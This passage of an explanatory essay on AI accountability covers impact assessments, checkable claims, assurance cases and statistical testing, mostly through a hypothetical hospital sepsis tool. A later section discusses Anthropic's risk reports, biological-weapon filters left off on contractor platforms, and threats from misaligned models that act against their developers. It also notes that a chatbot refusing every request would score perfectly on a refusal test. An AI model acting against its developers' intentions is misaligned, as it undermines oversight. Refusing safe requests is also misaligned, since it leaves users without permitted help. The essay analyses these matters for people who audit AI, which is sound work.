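| Patients with sepsis who get no alert | Treatment starts late because staff trust the tool | Very high, possibly fatal | 20 missed cases a month, with an unknown share treated late | Nurses continue their usual checks | Hours from first signs to treatment in missed cases |
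| Patients without sepsis who get an alert | Needless blood tests or antibiotics | Usually low | 220 false alerts a month, with an unknown share leading to treatment | A doctor examines the patient before prescribing | Share of false alerts followed by antibiotics |
| Patients unlike those in the training data | The tool misses them more often | Very high | Unknown until someone tests it | The provider reports results for each group | Sensitivity, the share of cases caught, in each group |
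| Nurses and doctors | Interruptions and extra work | Moderate | Almost certain, at about ten alerts a day | Staff can report useless alerts | Staff time spent on false alerts |
| Other patients on the ward | Longer waits while staff answer false alerts | Usually low, occasionally high | Likely on busy nights | Managers add staff at busy times | Waiting time after a patient calls for help |

An overall figure can hide harm to patients unlike those in the training data. Suppose 10 of the month's 100 sepsis patients have no earlier records at this hospital, and the tool catches 5 of those 10 and 75 of the other 90. It has caught 80 cases, enough to meet the claim made for it, but half the patients without records got no alert. The hospital will notice this only if someone thought of the group beforehand and arranged to record who belongs to it.

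The other patients on the ward are also easy to overlook, because the tool may never produce an alert about them. If each false alert takes a nurse 15 minutes, 220 false alerts a month take 55 hours, some of which nurses would otherwise have spent with these patients.

Several likelihoods are unknown. The assessment should mark them as unknown so the hospital knows what to measure, rather than enter a made-up "low" that would look like a finding.

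### Effects that appear at different times

Some harms happen on the first day, but others develop only after people have adapted to the system. If the hospital reviews everything after three months, it will be too late for some patients and too early to see whether nurses are losing skills. The assessment therefore needs a separate date for each effect. Suppose that the hospital switches the tool on on 1 March 2027:

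| Horizon | Effect | Indicator | Date of reading | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | A patient with sepsis gets no alert | Missed cases per 100, from a review of the month's charts | 15 April 2027, then monthly | Lead doctor for sepsis |
| Medium | Staff ignore alerts | Share of alerts after which someone examines the patient within 30 minutes | 1 September 2027, then every six months | Director of nursing |
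| Long | Staff become worse at recognising sepsis themselves | Share of simulated cases that nurses recognise without the tool | 1 March 2029, then yearly | Head of clinical training |
| Long | Access to care changes because managers rely on the tool and cut night staff | Doctors on duty at night per 100 patients | 1 March 2030, then yearly | Medical director |

The tool could reach the promised 80% while nurses ignored most of its alerts, so a good result in the first row does not predict a good result in the second. The hospital should also decide in advance which results would make it act. If it waits until September to decide whether having 60% of alerts examined is acceptable, it will probably accept that figure.

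The two long-term indicators need a baseline from before the tool is introduced. Without one, if nurses recognise 70% of the simulated cases in 2029, this could be a decline, an improvement or no change. The hospital can run the same exercise at little cost in February 2027, but it cannot recover the earlier figure after the nurses have worked with the tool for two years. Even with a baseline, a decline might have other causes, such as staff turnover, so measuring long-term effects properly takes studies designed for the purpose.

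### Canada's questionnaire and its score

Canadian federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, for systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone receives a benefit. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps the department takes to reduce that risk. Departments answer the questions at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then publish the final results. They must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

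The risk questions are worth up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, 10 of them for consultation. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. For example, a risk score of 90 is 53% of the maximum, which falls in Level III. The deduction lowers it to 76.5, or 45%, which falls in Level II.

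The level determines what the department must do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out these requirements, which in its April 2023 version include the following:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Who may decide | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system alone | None |
| II, moderate impact | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system alone | None |
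| III, high impact | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV, very high impact | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

From Level II upwards, departments must also tell people about the automation, and staff need more training at each higher level. At Level I, the department only has to publish a general explanation of how the system reaches common decisions. Some duties apply at every level, such as testing the data for bias, monitoring outcomes and telling people how to challenge a decision.

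The score makes projects comparable, and an outsider can recalculate it from the published answers, but the weights have odd consequences. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question would get 52 points, which is 31% of the maximum. Unless it got about 35 more points from other questions, it would stay at Level II and could make decisions without human involvement. A department could also skip consultation and still earn 67 of the 77 mitigation points, or 87%, which is enough for the deduction.

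The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it is lenient for risk questions, where a department that knows little about its system can end up with a lower level than one that has investigated.

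### One published assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada, the department that runs unemployment insurance, used an older version of the questionnaire to assess a model that sorts claims. Officers recalculate a person's benefits when new information arrives, which has created about 300,000 tasks a year since 2013. The number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the cases with no predicted change so officers could concentrate on the rest.

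Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the project a risk score of 30, which puts it at Level I. Eighteen of the 30 points come from questions about data, including 4 for using personal information and 4 for connecting to other computer systems. The department rated the effects on rights, equality and dignity, health, economic interests and the environment as "little to no impact", and each rating added one point. The project earned 29 mitigation points but got no deduction from its risk score. At Level I, it needed no expert review and no notice to claimants.

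The written reasons for these ratings are thin. The same paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload answers six different questions, including why the effects would be brief, why they would be small for people's rights, and why they would be small for people's equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. Another paragraph about the backlog is the reason given for both the health and environment ratings. A faster queue may well be good for claimants, but it is no reason to expect that a wrong prediction would do them little harm.

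The answer on economic interests is more informative. The department says that the model is 90% accurate at identifying claims whose benefits would stay the same, and that the worst case is a claimant who is owed more money but whose claim the model marks as unchanged. But the percentage is ambiguous. It may be the share of claims marked "no change" that really need none. If the department then closed 100,000 such claims, 10,000 of them would be mistakes, and some would belong to people who are owed money. Or it may be the share of claims needing no change that the model correctly identifies, in which case it does not measure how many underpaid people the model misses.

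To guard against this, the department's officers check a random sample of the claims with no predicted change, and they recalculate any claim if the claimant asks. But people who haven't been told about the system may not know to ask. The random checks are more useful, since they could show how many underpaid claimants the model misses, if the department published the results.

Some answers also conflict. The department answered that the system would interface with others, but later earned a point for using the information in a closed system with no connection to any other. It stated that the process would not be difficult to explain, but that the system could not produce reasons for its recommendations when required. The department consulted five internal groups, including legal services and the privacy office, but nobody outside the federal government.

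Level I may still be right, because the department can correct an underpayment later and a long queue also harms people who are owed money. The published answers are too weak to show that Level I is right, but they let a reader find the gaps in an afternoon. That would have been impossible if the department had published only the level.

Evidence about completed assessments is limited. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that by August 2024 the employment, transport and veterans' departments and the federal police had all put systems through the process. Officials had also revised the criteria and scoring since the requirement took effect in April 2019. This shows that departments use the questionnaire, but not how often an assessment led them to change or abandon a system.

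### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, gives the current wording. The requirement applies to public bodies, and to private organisations that provide public services, when they use a system that the Act lists as high-risk because of what it is used for. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, are exempt. The requirement also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance.

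The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also cover human oversight and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and updates the assessment when any of the information in it changes. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider.

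Like the right to an explanation, this duty probably does not cover the sepsis tool, even in a public hospital, because the Act does not list the tool's use. But the list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so the hospital might fall under Article 27 if the provider sold the tool for deciding whom an emergency department treats first.

Article 27 does not require the deployer to choose an indicator, set a date for measuring it or consult the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission said it was preparing guidelines with a template. Unless the template adds such requirements, a deployer could comply with forecasts that nobody can check later. Article 27 also does not itself require the deployer to publish the assessment, so outsiders may find it harder to examine than a Canadian one.

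The European Union's July 2026 amendment kept the duty but reduced the paperwork. Many deployers must already do a data protection impact assessment, a review under EU privacy law of the risks of using personal data. The amendment lets them refer to the relevant parts of that document or copy them into the new assessment. This saves work where the two overlap, as they do on the security of patient records. But a data protection assessment may contain little about missed cases or ignored alerts, so a deployer who mainly copies from it could overlook these harms.

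The duty, like the other rules for listed systems, now applies only from December 2027. *AI Omnibus*, by the European civil society organisation ECNL, criticises the delay and warns that providers may rush non-compliant systems to market before then. ECNL also objects that lawmakers made substantial changes without properly assessing their impact.

### Makers who assess themselves

Andrew Selbst, a law professor, examines a basic weakness of these schemes in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). The people who build a system have most of the information about it, so a regulator has to rely on them to assess it in good faith. But companies want to avoid liability and make money, and they have enough discretion to comply on paper without changing much. A provider that suspects its sepsis tool works badly for some group has a reason not to check, because a written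 finding could later help a patient sue.

Deployers face the same problem. Under Article 27, a public body uses information from the provider to work out the risks, so it may unknowingly repeat the provider's omissions. The Canadian department developed its own model and didn't rely on an outside provider for this information, but it was still judging a project that it wanted to launch.

Selbst distinguishes two aims of the assessments. The first is to make companies reduce harm early, which he expects to be hard in the short term. The second is to create records that policymakers can learn from, and these can be valuable even if compliance is imperfect. The benefits assessment supports him here, since its repeated paragraphs and conflicting answers are informative, though presumably not in a way the department intended. The records are only useful in this way if someone outside the organisation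 can read them.

Outside assessors would have less reason to be lenient, but at the design stage there may be no finished system for them to examine. It therefore seems sensible to let the makers write the first assessment and give others the means to challenge it. Canada's rules partly do this. When a department uses proprietary software, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires it to keep the government's right to test the system and to let external parties audit it. Departments must also publish expert reviews, or a summary of them, before a system goes into use. Neither protection would have helped much with the benefits model, because the department's own answers put it at the level where no expert review is needed.

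### People who have no part in the assessment

*Assembling Accountability* (2021), by Moss, Watkins and colleagues at the research institute Data & Society, argues that assessors never measure harm directly. They choose a proxy, such as a score or an error rate, and call that the impact. If the people who may be harmed have no part in the choice, the assessment can measure the impact accurately and still miss the harm. Moss and colleagues therefore want affected communities to help define what an assessment measures.

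For the sepsis tool, the hospital might measure missed cases and staff time. Patients might also mention that nurses wake them at night to check false alerts, or that nobody told them a computer was involved. In the Canadian case, the department answered that its clients were not "particularly vulnerable" and that the stakes were not very high. It did not ask any unemployed people waiting for a correction to their benefits, who might have answered differently.

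The hospital should consult patients because they can supply information that its staff lack, but there are good reasons not to rely on consultation alone. Consultation takes time, the people who attend may not be typical, and patients cannot be expected to predict how a model will fail. An organisation can also hold a meeting, record that it consulted the public and change nothing. The hospital could ask a group of former sepsis patients to review the table of harms before it chooses the indicators, and record which suggestions it rejected and why. A later checker could then see whether the consultation had any effect.

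## Writing claims that evidence can settle

A hospital can use an impact assessment to decide which harms to look for, but the provider's brochure may describe the sepsis tool only as "accurate". If that means the share of admissions the tool judges correctly, a tool performing exactly at its claimed limits is 88% accurate, because it misses 20 patients and gives 220 false alerts among 2,000 admissions. A tool that never gave an alert would be 95% accurate, because 1,900 of the patients do not have sepsis, so a hospital that compared the two on accuracy alone would choose the tool that detects no cases.

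### The parts of a checkable claim

Turning a need into something a tester can measure takes several steps, and each can lose part of the meaning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a method from the University of York, gives the example of a car whose software must identify pedestrians near a crossing "in their correct position". Engineers might require that the box the model draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the whole person. But a box of the right size in the wrong place would pass, so they also need to limit the position error, for example to 5 pixels. The guidance also includes requirements for robustness, such as recognising people whatever their pose.

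For the sepsis tool, the same work might produce this claim:

| Part | What the claim states | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 3.2, with the alert threshold at 0.6 | The provider answers a bad result by pointing to another version |
| Population | Adults admitted to this hospital's general wards | Results from another hospital's patients stand in for these |
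| Conditions of use | Nurses take pulse, temperature and blood pressure at least every four hours | Nobody knows whether the tool or the missing readings caused a failure |
| Measure | Share of sepsis cases with an alert before a doctor orders antibiotics, and share of admissions with any alert | Alerts that come too late count as successes |
| Threshold | At least 80% of cases and at most 15% of admissions | Any result can pass |
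| Required confidence | The whole 95% confidence interval for each share meets the threshold | One lucky month passes |
| Ground truth | Two doctors read each chart without seeing the alerts, and a third settles disagreements | The tool's own alerts influence who counts as having sepsis |
| Checker | The hospital's audit office, with a statistician whom the provider does not pay | The provider marks its own work |
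| Lapse | 1 March 2028, or any earlier change to the model, the threshold or the nurses' schedule | An old result describes a system that no longer exists |

A confidence interval is a range computed from a sample, using a method whose ranges contain the true value a stated share of the time. For 83 cases caught out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 89%, so one month with that result would not settle this claim.

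The source of ground truth can change a result as much as the model can. Hawkins and colleagues cite research on eye disease in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists discussed their disagreements to settle the correct answers than when the answers came from a majority vote among the same three.

The threshold needs its own justification. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving it from an existing system's performance, from standards, or from the views of experts and users. If nurses with a paper checklist already catch 85 of every 100 cases, replacing the checklist with a tool that catches 80 would make care worse, even though the tool met its claim.

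An expiry condition is easy to ignore once it has been written. Brundage and colleagues (2026) want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. The hospital could arrange this by having its software withdraw the claim from the tool's information page whenever the version number changes.

### "The tool is fair"

A claim of fairness has to name a measure, because a tool can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose that the 2,000 admissions consist of two groups of 1,000, and that 70 people in group A and 30 in group B have sepsis. The tool performs exactly at its claimed limits:

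| Measure | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 56 of 70 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | Yes |
| Share of admissions with an alert | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | Yes |
| Share of alerts that are right | 56 of 150 (37%) | 24 of 150 (16%) | No |
| Share of patients without sepsis who get an alert | 94 of 930 (10%) | 126 of 970 (13%) | No |

The first three rows are connected by a formula:

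share of alerts that are right = (share of cases caught × share of patients with sepsis) / share of admissions with an alert

The share of alerts that are right is 0.80 × 0.07 / 0.15 ≈ 0.37 for group A and 0.80 × 0.03 / 0.15 = 0.16 for group B. The provider could raise 210 alerts in group A and 90 in group B, which would make about 27% of alerts right in each. But then 21% of group A and 9% of group B would get alerts. As long as sepsis is more common in one group, no tool that catches any cases can give both groups the same share of cases caught, share of patients alerted and share of alerts that are right.

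The hospital therefore has to decide which inequality matters most. Since a missed case can be fatal, it could reasonably choose the difference in the share of cases caught. It might then claim that version 3.2 catches at least 80% of cases in each group and that the two rates differ by no more than five percentage points. The claim needs the 80% minimum because a tool that caught only 40% of cases in both groups would still meet the five-point limit.

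Checking such a claim also requires test data with enough people from each group. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting acute kidney failure where 93.6% of the training data came from men. Test data with the same imbalance would include too few women.

### Holding developers to account

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, argue that outsiders also need precise claims to hold developers to account. AI companies had already adopted many ethics principles, but outsiders often couldn't tell whether the companies followed them. A promise to act in line with society's interests rules out almost nothing, but someone with the right records can prove that a company broke a promise to follow its published rules for using data.

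The 2020 paper argues that people affected by AI deserve to be able to examine developers' claims, and that customers and lawmakers can demand more of developers once they can check more of those claims. It also argues that a company may cut corners on safety because it fears that its rivals are doing so, and that credible evidence about the rivals would weaken that motive.

The argument has limits, and the paper acknowledges some of them. Not every important claim can be verified, and governments and standards bodies still have to give developers reasons to behave well. Developers can also choose where to be precise. For example, the sepsis tool's provider could publish exact figures for the tool's speed but remain vague about the cases it misses.

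The paper's ten recommendations included outside audits, rewards for people who find biases or safety flaws, better records for safety-critical systems, and public funding for academics' computing power. By January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, government institutes in Britain and the United States had tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. But most outside assessments still relied on public information and products. Developers usually granted deeper access through one-off contracts, and could substantially influence the assessments' timing, scope and publication.

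*Verifiable Claim for AI System Artifacts*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, suggests a shared platform where developers publish claims, auditors issue certificates and users report problems, with a procedure for disputes. It warns that such platforms can be expensive and that the third parties who verify the claims may not be trustworthy.

### Building an assurance case

No single measurement can settle a claim as broad as "The tool is safe on our wards." An assurance case divides such a claim into sub-claims, gives evidence for each, and includes an argument for why the evidence supports it. Any sub-claim without support is an assumption. Engineers call the document a safety case when its main claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965.

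AMLAS provides standard arguments for the machine-learning part of a safety case, in six stages that run from defining the scope to deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a car's emergency braking system and reports that the full process yields 34 items of evidence. A much smaller sketch for the hospital could begin with the claim that, until 1 March 2028, patients with sepsis on the general wards will be treated no later with version 3.2 than they were without it.

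| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirements are strict enough | A tool that catches 80% of cases adds to the nurses' checks and does not replace them | Last year's treatment times, and a review by sepsis doctors |
| 2. Version 3.2 meets the requirements here | The stored cases resemble future patients | Test results on the hospital's own records |
| 3. Alerts reach a nurse in time | The trial used the installed version and the ward's normal equipment | Version records and timed alerts |
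| 4. Staff respond to alerts and keep checking patients who have none | Behaviour in a long trial predicts behaviour afterwards | Observations on two wards over three months |

The fourth sub-claim covers more than the model. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that approaches such as AMLAS help make the AI function safe but do not fully address how clinicians work with it. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, which applies AMLAS to a tool for sepsis treatment, also argues that safety considerations are meaningful only within the wider clinical setting.

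The tests should reflect that setting too. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson point out in *Verification of the learned model* that a self-driving car's robustness to changes in image contrast is less meaningful than its robustness to changes in weather. For the sepsis tool, a test with late laboratory results would be more useful than one that added random noise to every reading.

### A doubt that defeats a sub-claim

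Reviewers should look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) found that conventional assurance cases struggled with systems based on machine learning, and made a systematic search for defeaters part of its method. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a month in which the tool caught only 65 of 100 cases. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the claim but leaves open whether it is true.

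Suppose a nurse points out that all the stored records date from when nurses took readings every four hours, but they now take them every eight hours at night. The tool may still catch 80% of cases, but the stored cases no longer resemble future patients, so the argument for sub-claim 2 fails. Under the rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), that sub-claim and every claim above it count as unsupported until the team resolves the doubt. The hospital therefore has no adequate case for its main claim, even though the doubt doesn't affect the other three sub-claims.

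The hospital can remove some night readings from the stored records and run the test again. If the tool still meets its limits, the team has answered the doubt. If not, the hospital can restore the four-hour schedule or stop relying on the tool at night. It should keep a record in either case, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends writing down the reason for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and its severity. The reasons matter most when a team dismisses a doubt, because a reviewer needs to see whether the dismissal was justified.

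### A public argument about an advanced AI model

Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on safety cases for the most capable AI systems because it tends to justify a release after development, on the grounds that tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers build their case from decisions made throughout the design as well as from tests. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a formality that approves what an organisation has already decided.

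In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a Risk Report on whether its systems could cause a catastrophe. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing one by automating research. Its reasons were that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that AI research would serve as an early indicator for other fields.

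METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument claim by claim in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It found that the main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model, Opus 4.6. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance". An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.

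Five of the 16 participants had first given other answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also raised the undercutting defeater that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI could speed up research dangerously by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

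METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It relied largely on its own evaluations and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it requested no redactions.

A different part of the February report failed because it had overlooked a source of risk, the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons were off on these platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the gap in its next report, in August,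 and changed February's rating from "very low" to "low". Its review of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company said it now considered other, similar problems more likely.

### Claims that resist checking

The August report also claims that Anthropic's list of possible threats from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, is sufficient. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), arguing that ruling out the eight listed threats does not rule out others. No test can prove that a list of threats is complete. Anthropic could instead claim that several outside teams had searched for further threats for a stated time and found none, which would be a much weaker claim but a checkable one.

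Some claims can't be checked against a known right answer. Doctors may disagree about how much fluid a patient with sepsis needs, and nobody can observe what would have happened with a different dose. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes an experiment that relied on expert judgement instead. It counted recommendations as unsafe if most clinicians would consider them inappropriate, and an independent panel of intensive care doctors validated them. This works for obvious mistakes, but the panel might also reject a treatment that was better than the usual one. A provider could therefore claim that its system avoids doses the panel considers dangerous, without claiming that it recommends the best dose.

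Other effects are too rare to measure directly. Suppose the provider claims that its tool contributes to fewer than one avoidable death per 100,000 admissions. Even if no such death occurred, the hospital would need about 300,000 admissions to support the claim with 95% confidence. That would take twelve and a half years, and the tool would have changed many times by then. The hospital could instead count near misses, such as alerts that arrived an hour late, and limit the damage by requiring nurses to continue their own checks. It may have to decide whether to buy the tool before it can verify effects that take years to appear, such as a loss of nursing skill.

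Proxies can also become less informative over time. Capability tests are a common substitute for evidence about catastrophes, since nobody can wait for a catastrophe to collect that evidence. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it was less confident in its assessment of its unreleased Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

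Words such as "harmless" are hard to test because any measure captures only part of what they mean. A developer might measure how many of 1,000 dangerous requests a chatbot refuses. A chatbot that refused every request, including safe ones, would get a perfect score, and one with a high score could still give bad medical advice. The developer should report the result as a refusal rate and make separate claims about other harms.

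Changing a definition can also change whether a claim is true. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says the company's models may significantly help people trying to make such weapons but do not meet the new threshold. Someone told only that the models are below the threshold would not learn about this possible help, so a claim should include the definition it uses and the definition's date.

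If no proxy or narrower claim is good enough, the provider can still state what it has not established. For example, "We have not tested this tool on children" is precise and true, and gives the hospital a reason to keep the tool off the children's ward.

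## Testing claims before release

The hospital can now test its claim that version 3.2 of the sepsis tool, with its alert threshold at 0.6, catches at least 80% of sepsis cases on the general wards while alerting on at most 15% of admissions. BSI, the British standards body, notes that testing a neural network on every possible input would be ideal, but there are far too many, and good performance on some inputs may not carry over to others. Testers can therefore use only a sample of inputs, and the test's value depends on how they choose it.

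### The steps of a valid test

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, compare a learned system to a vegetable knife trained on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. The knife squashes bent cucumbers and fails on unripe melons. A buyer would want to know how likely it is to fail on a vegetable in a private kitchen in Europe, and that probability might be different in a restaurant. To find it, a tester needs a precise definition of where people will use the system, minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and a test on independent random samples.

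The first step is to define the population. Nobody can write down a formula for the hospital's future patients, so Nessler and colleagues suggest describing a procedure for collecting cases one at a time. The description should be clear enough that outside experts would understand it in the same way. Suppose the provider finished training version 3.2 on 30 September 2026. The hospital could define its cases as all adults admitted to the general wards from October to January, about 8,000 people, 400 of them with sepsis. The tool would process their readings without showing anyone its alerts. These months leave out the summer, so the hospital also has to assume that sepsis looks much the same then.

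The second step is to draw the sample after training has ended. Information about the test cases must not reach the training process, whether through related data or the engineers' memory. If the patients arrived after the model was finished, anyone can confirm that from the dates. An older sample that nobody had opened would be just as good statistically, but an outsider would have to trust that nobody had. Some new admissions may not be fully independent because the training data includes an earlier stay by the same patient, so the hospital should report results for these patients separately.

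For the same reason, Nessler and colleagues reject using a fixed set of test cases to certify products. Researchers use such sets to compare training methods, but once a sale depends on the result, nobody can rule out that some of the test cases influenced the training.

The tester sets the measure, the threshold and the rules for awkward cases before seeing any results. For example, when a hospital tests an AI tool, some patients may go home before a nurse has taken a full set of readings. If the hospital decides whether to count them after seeing the results, it can choose the answer that lets the tool pass. The hospital also needs to check the records themselves. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) puts this as two questions, "is it the right data?" and "is the data right?"

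Fourth, the tester runs the test once. Suppose a tool that really catches exactly 80% of cases has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. A provider that tried 20 slightly different versions of it, each on a new sample, would have about a 40% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40). If the provider published only that pass, the hospital could not tell that there had been other attempts. The provider can still improve a tool that fails, but it then needs a new sample and should report the first failure too.

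Finally, the tester reports the result with its uncertainty, the number of cases, and any cases left out.

### How many cases are enough

A tester can find a 95% confidence interval by trying out possible true rates. If the tool's true rate is q, the share it catches in a sample of n cases will, about 95% of the time, be no further from q than

1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

The interval contains every value of q for which the observed share is within this distance. Statisticians call it the Wilson interval.

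Suppose the tool catches 85 of 100 cases. If its true rate were 80%, about 95% of samples this size would give a rate within 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 7.8 percentage points, of 80%. The observed 85% is only 5 points away, so 80% remains plausible, as does every other rate from about 77% to 91%. If the tool caught 85% of 400 cases, the 7.8 points would shrink to 3.9, and 80% would no longer be plausible.

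| Result | Share caught | 95% interval | Shows at least 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 of 100 cases | 85% | 77% to 91% | No |
| 340 of 400 cases | 85% | 81% to 88% | Yes |
| 34 of 40 cases in a subgroup | 85% | 71% to 93% | No |

The first test used too few cases to confirm or refute the claim. Testing four times as many would make the interval about half as wide.

A good tool can also fail by bad luck. With 400 cases, the tool has to catch at least 336 for the whole interval to lie above 80%. If its true rate is 85%, it will pass about three times in four. With 100 cases, it would need to catch 88 and would pass only about one time in four. For a 90% chance of passing, the hospital would need about 620 cases, or just over six months of admissions. A tool whose true rate is exactly 80% will nearly always fail, so a provider that wants to claim 80% needs a tool that does noticeably better.

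The subgroup in the table is patients with no earlier records at the hospital, who make up about 10 of the 100 sepsis cases in a month and 40 of the 400 cases. The tool catches the same share of them as of everyone else, but 40 cases are too few to show that the true share is at least 80%. The hospital would need 40 months to collect 400 such cases, and the claim would have lapsed by then. It could combine its records with those of similar hospitals, but the claim would then be about all the hospitals together. Or it could accept the weaker claim that the tool catches at least 71% of cases in this group, which the data support.

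The hospital should name the subgroups before the test. If it calculates a separate 95% interval for each of 20 groups, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. Someone who searches through enough groups will find one where the tool seems to fail, or one where it seems to do well enough to advertise.

Finding the missed cases takes a lot of work, because doctors have to read the charts of patients who had no alert. Nessler and colleagues accept that testers may draw more cases from critical areas, as long as they correct for it mathematically. In one month, for example, doctors might read all 300 charts with an alert and find 80 cases of sepsis. They could then read a random 340 of the other 1,700 charts, which is one in five. If they found 4 cases, they would estimate that the tool had missed 20 and caught 80%. Because 4 is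 a small number, the true number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 47, so the tool could have caught between 63% and 92% of cases that month. The doctors would have avoided two-thirds of the reading, but they could not say whether the tool met the claim.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the provider also claims that the software fails to deliver fewer than 1 in 10,000 alerts. A test may well find no failures at all, and the formula above is a poor guide to such rare events. If each alert fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n alerts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

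(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", a tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials in all to support the same claim.

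A hospital that has 300 alerts a month would wait more than eight years for 30,000. The software's provider could run 30,000 artificial alerts through it in a night, and the results would be good evidence if those alerts varied as real ones do. If the provider replayed the same 300 alerts 100 times, it would learn little more than it did from the first run, and it might never see a failure that happens only when the hospital's network is overloaded.

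### What European law and standards require

Nessler and colleagues criticised the 2023 draft of the EU AI Act for demanding a huge amount of documentation without setting a testable level of quality. The draft required test data to be "sufficiently representative", which they considered meaningless unless the tester draws the data at random, from a well-defined population, after training. They also thought it futile to regulate training data for fairness, because developers cannot ensure that every training example has an equal effect on the model. In their view, only a test of the finished model can show whether it is fair.

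One of the three, Thomas Doms, was responsible for AI services at TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company that would presumably gain from compulsory tests, though the statistical argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The paper overstates its case in claiming that a trustworthy system differs from a careless one "exclusively" in how precisely someone has defined its use and tested it for that purpose. A test of 400 patients would probably miss a fault that affects one patient in 10,000, but a developer who looked for gaps in the training data might find it.

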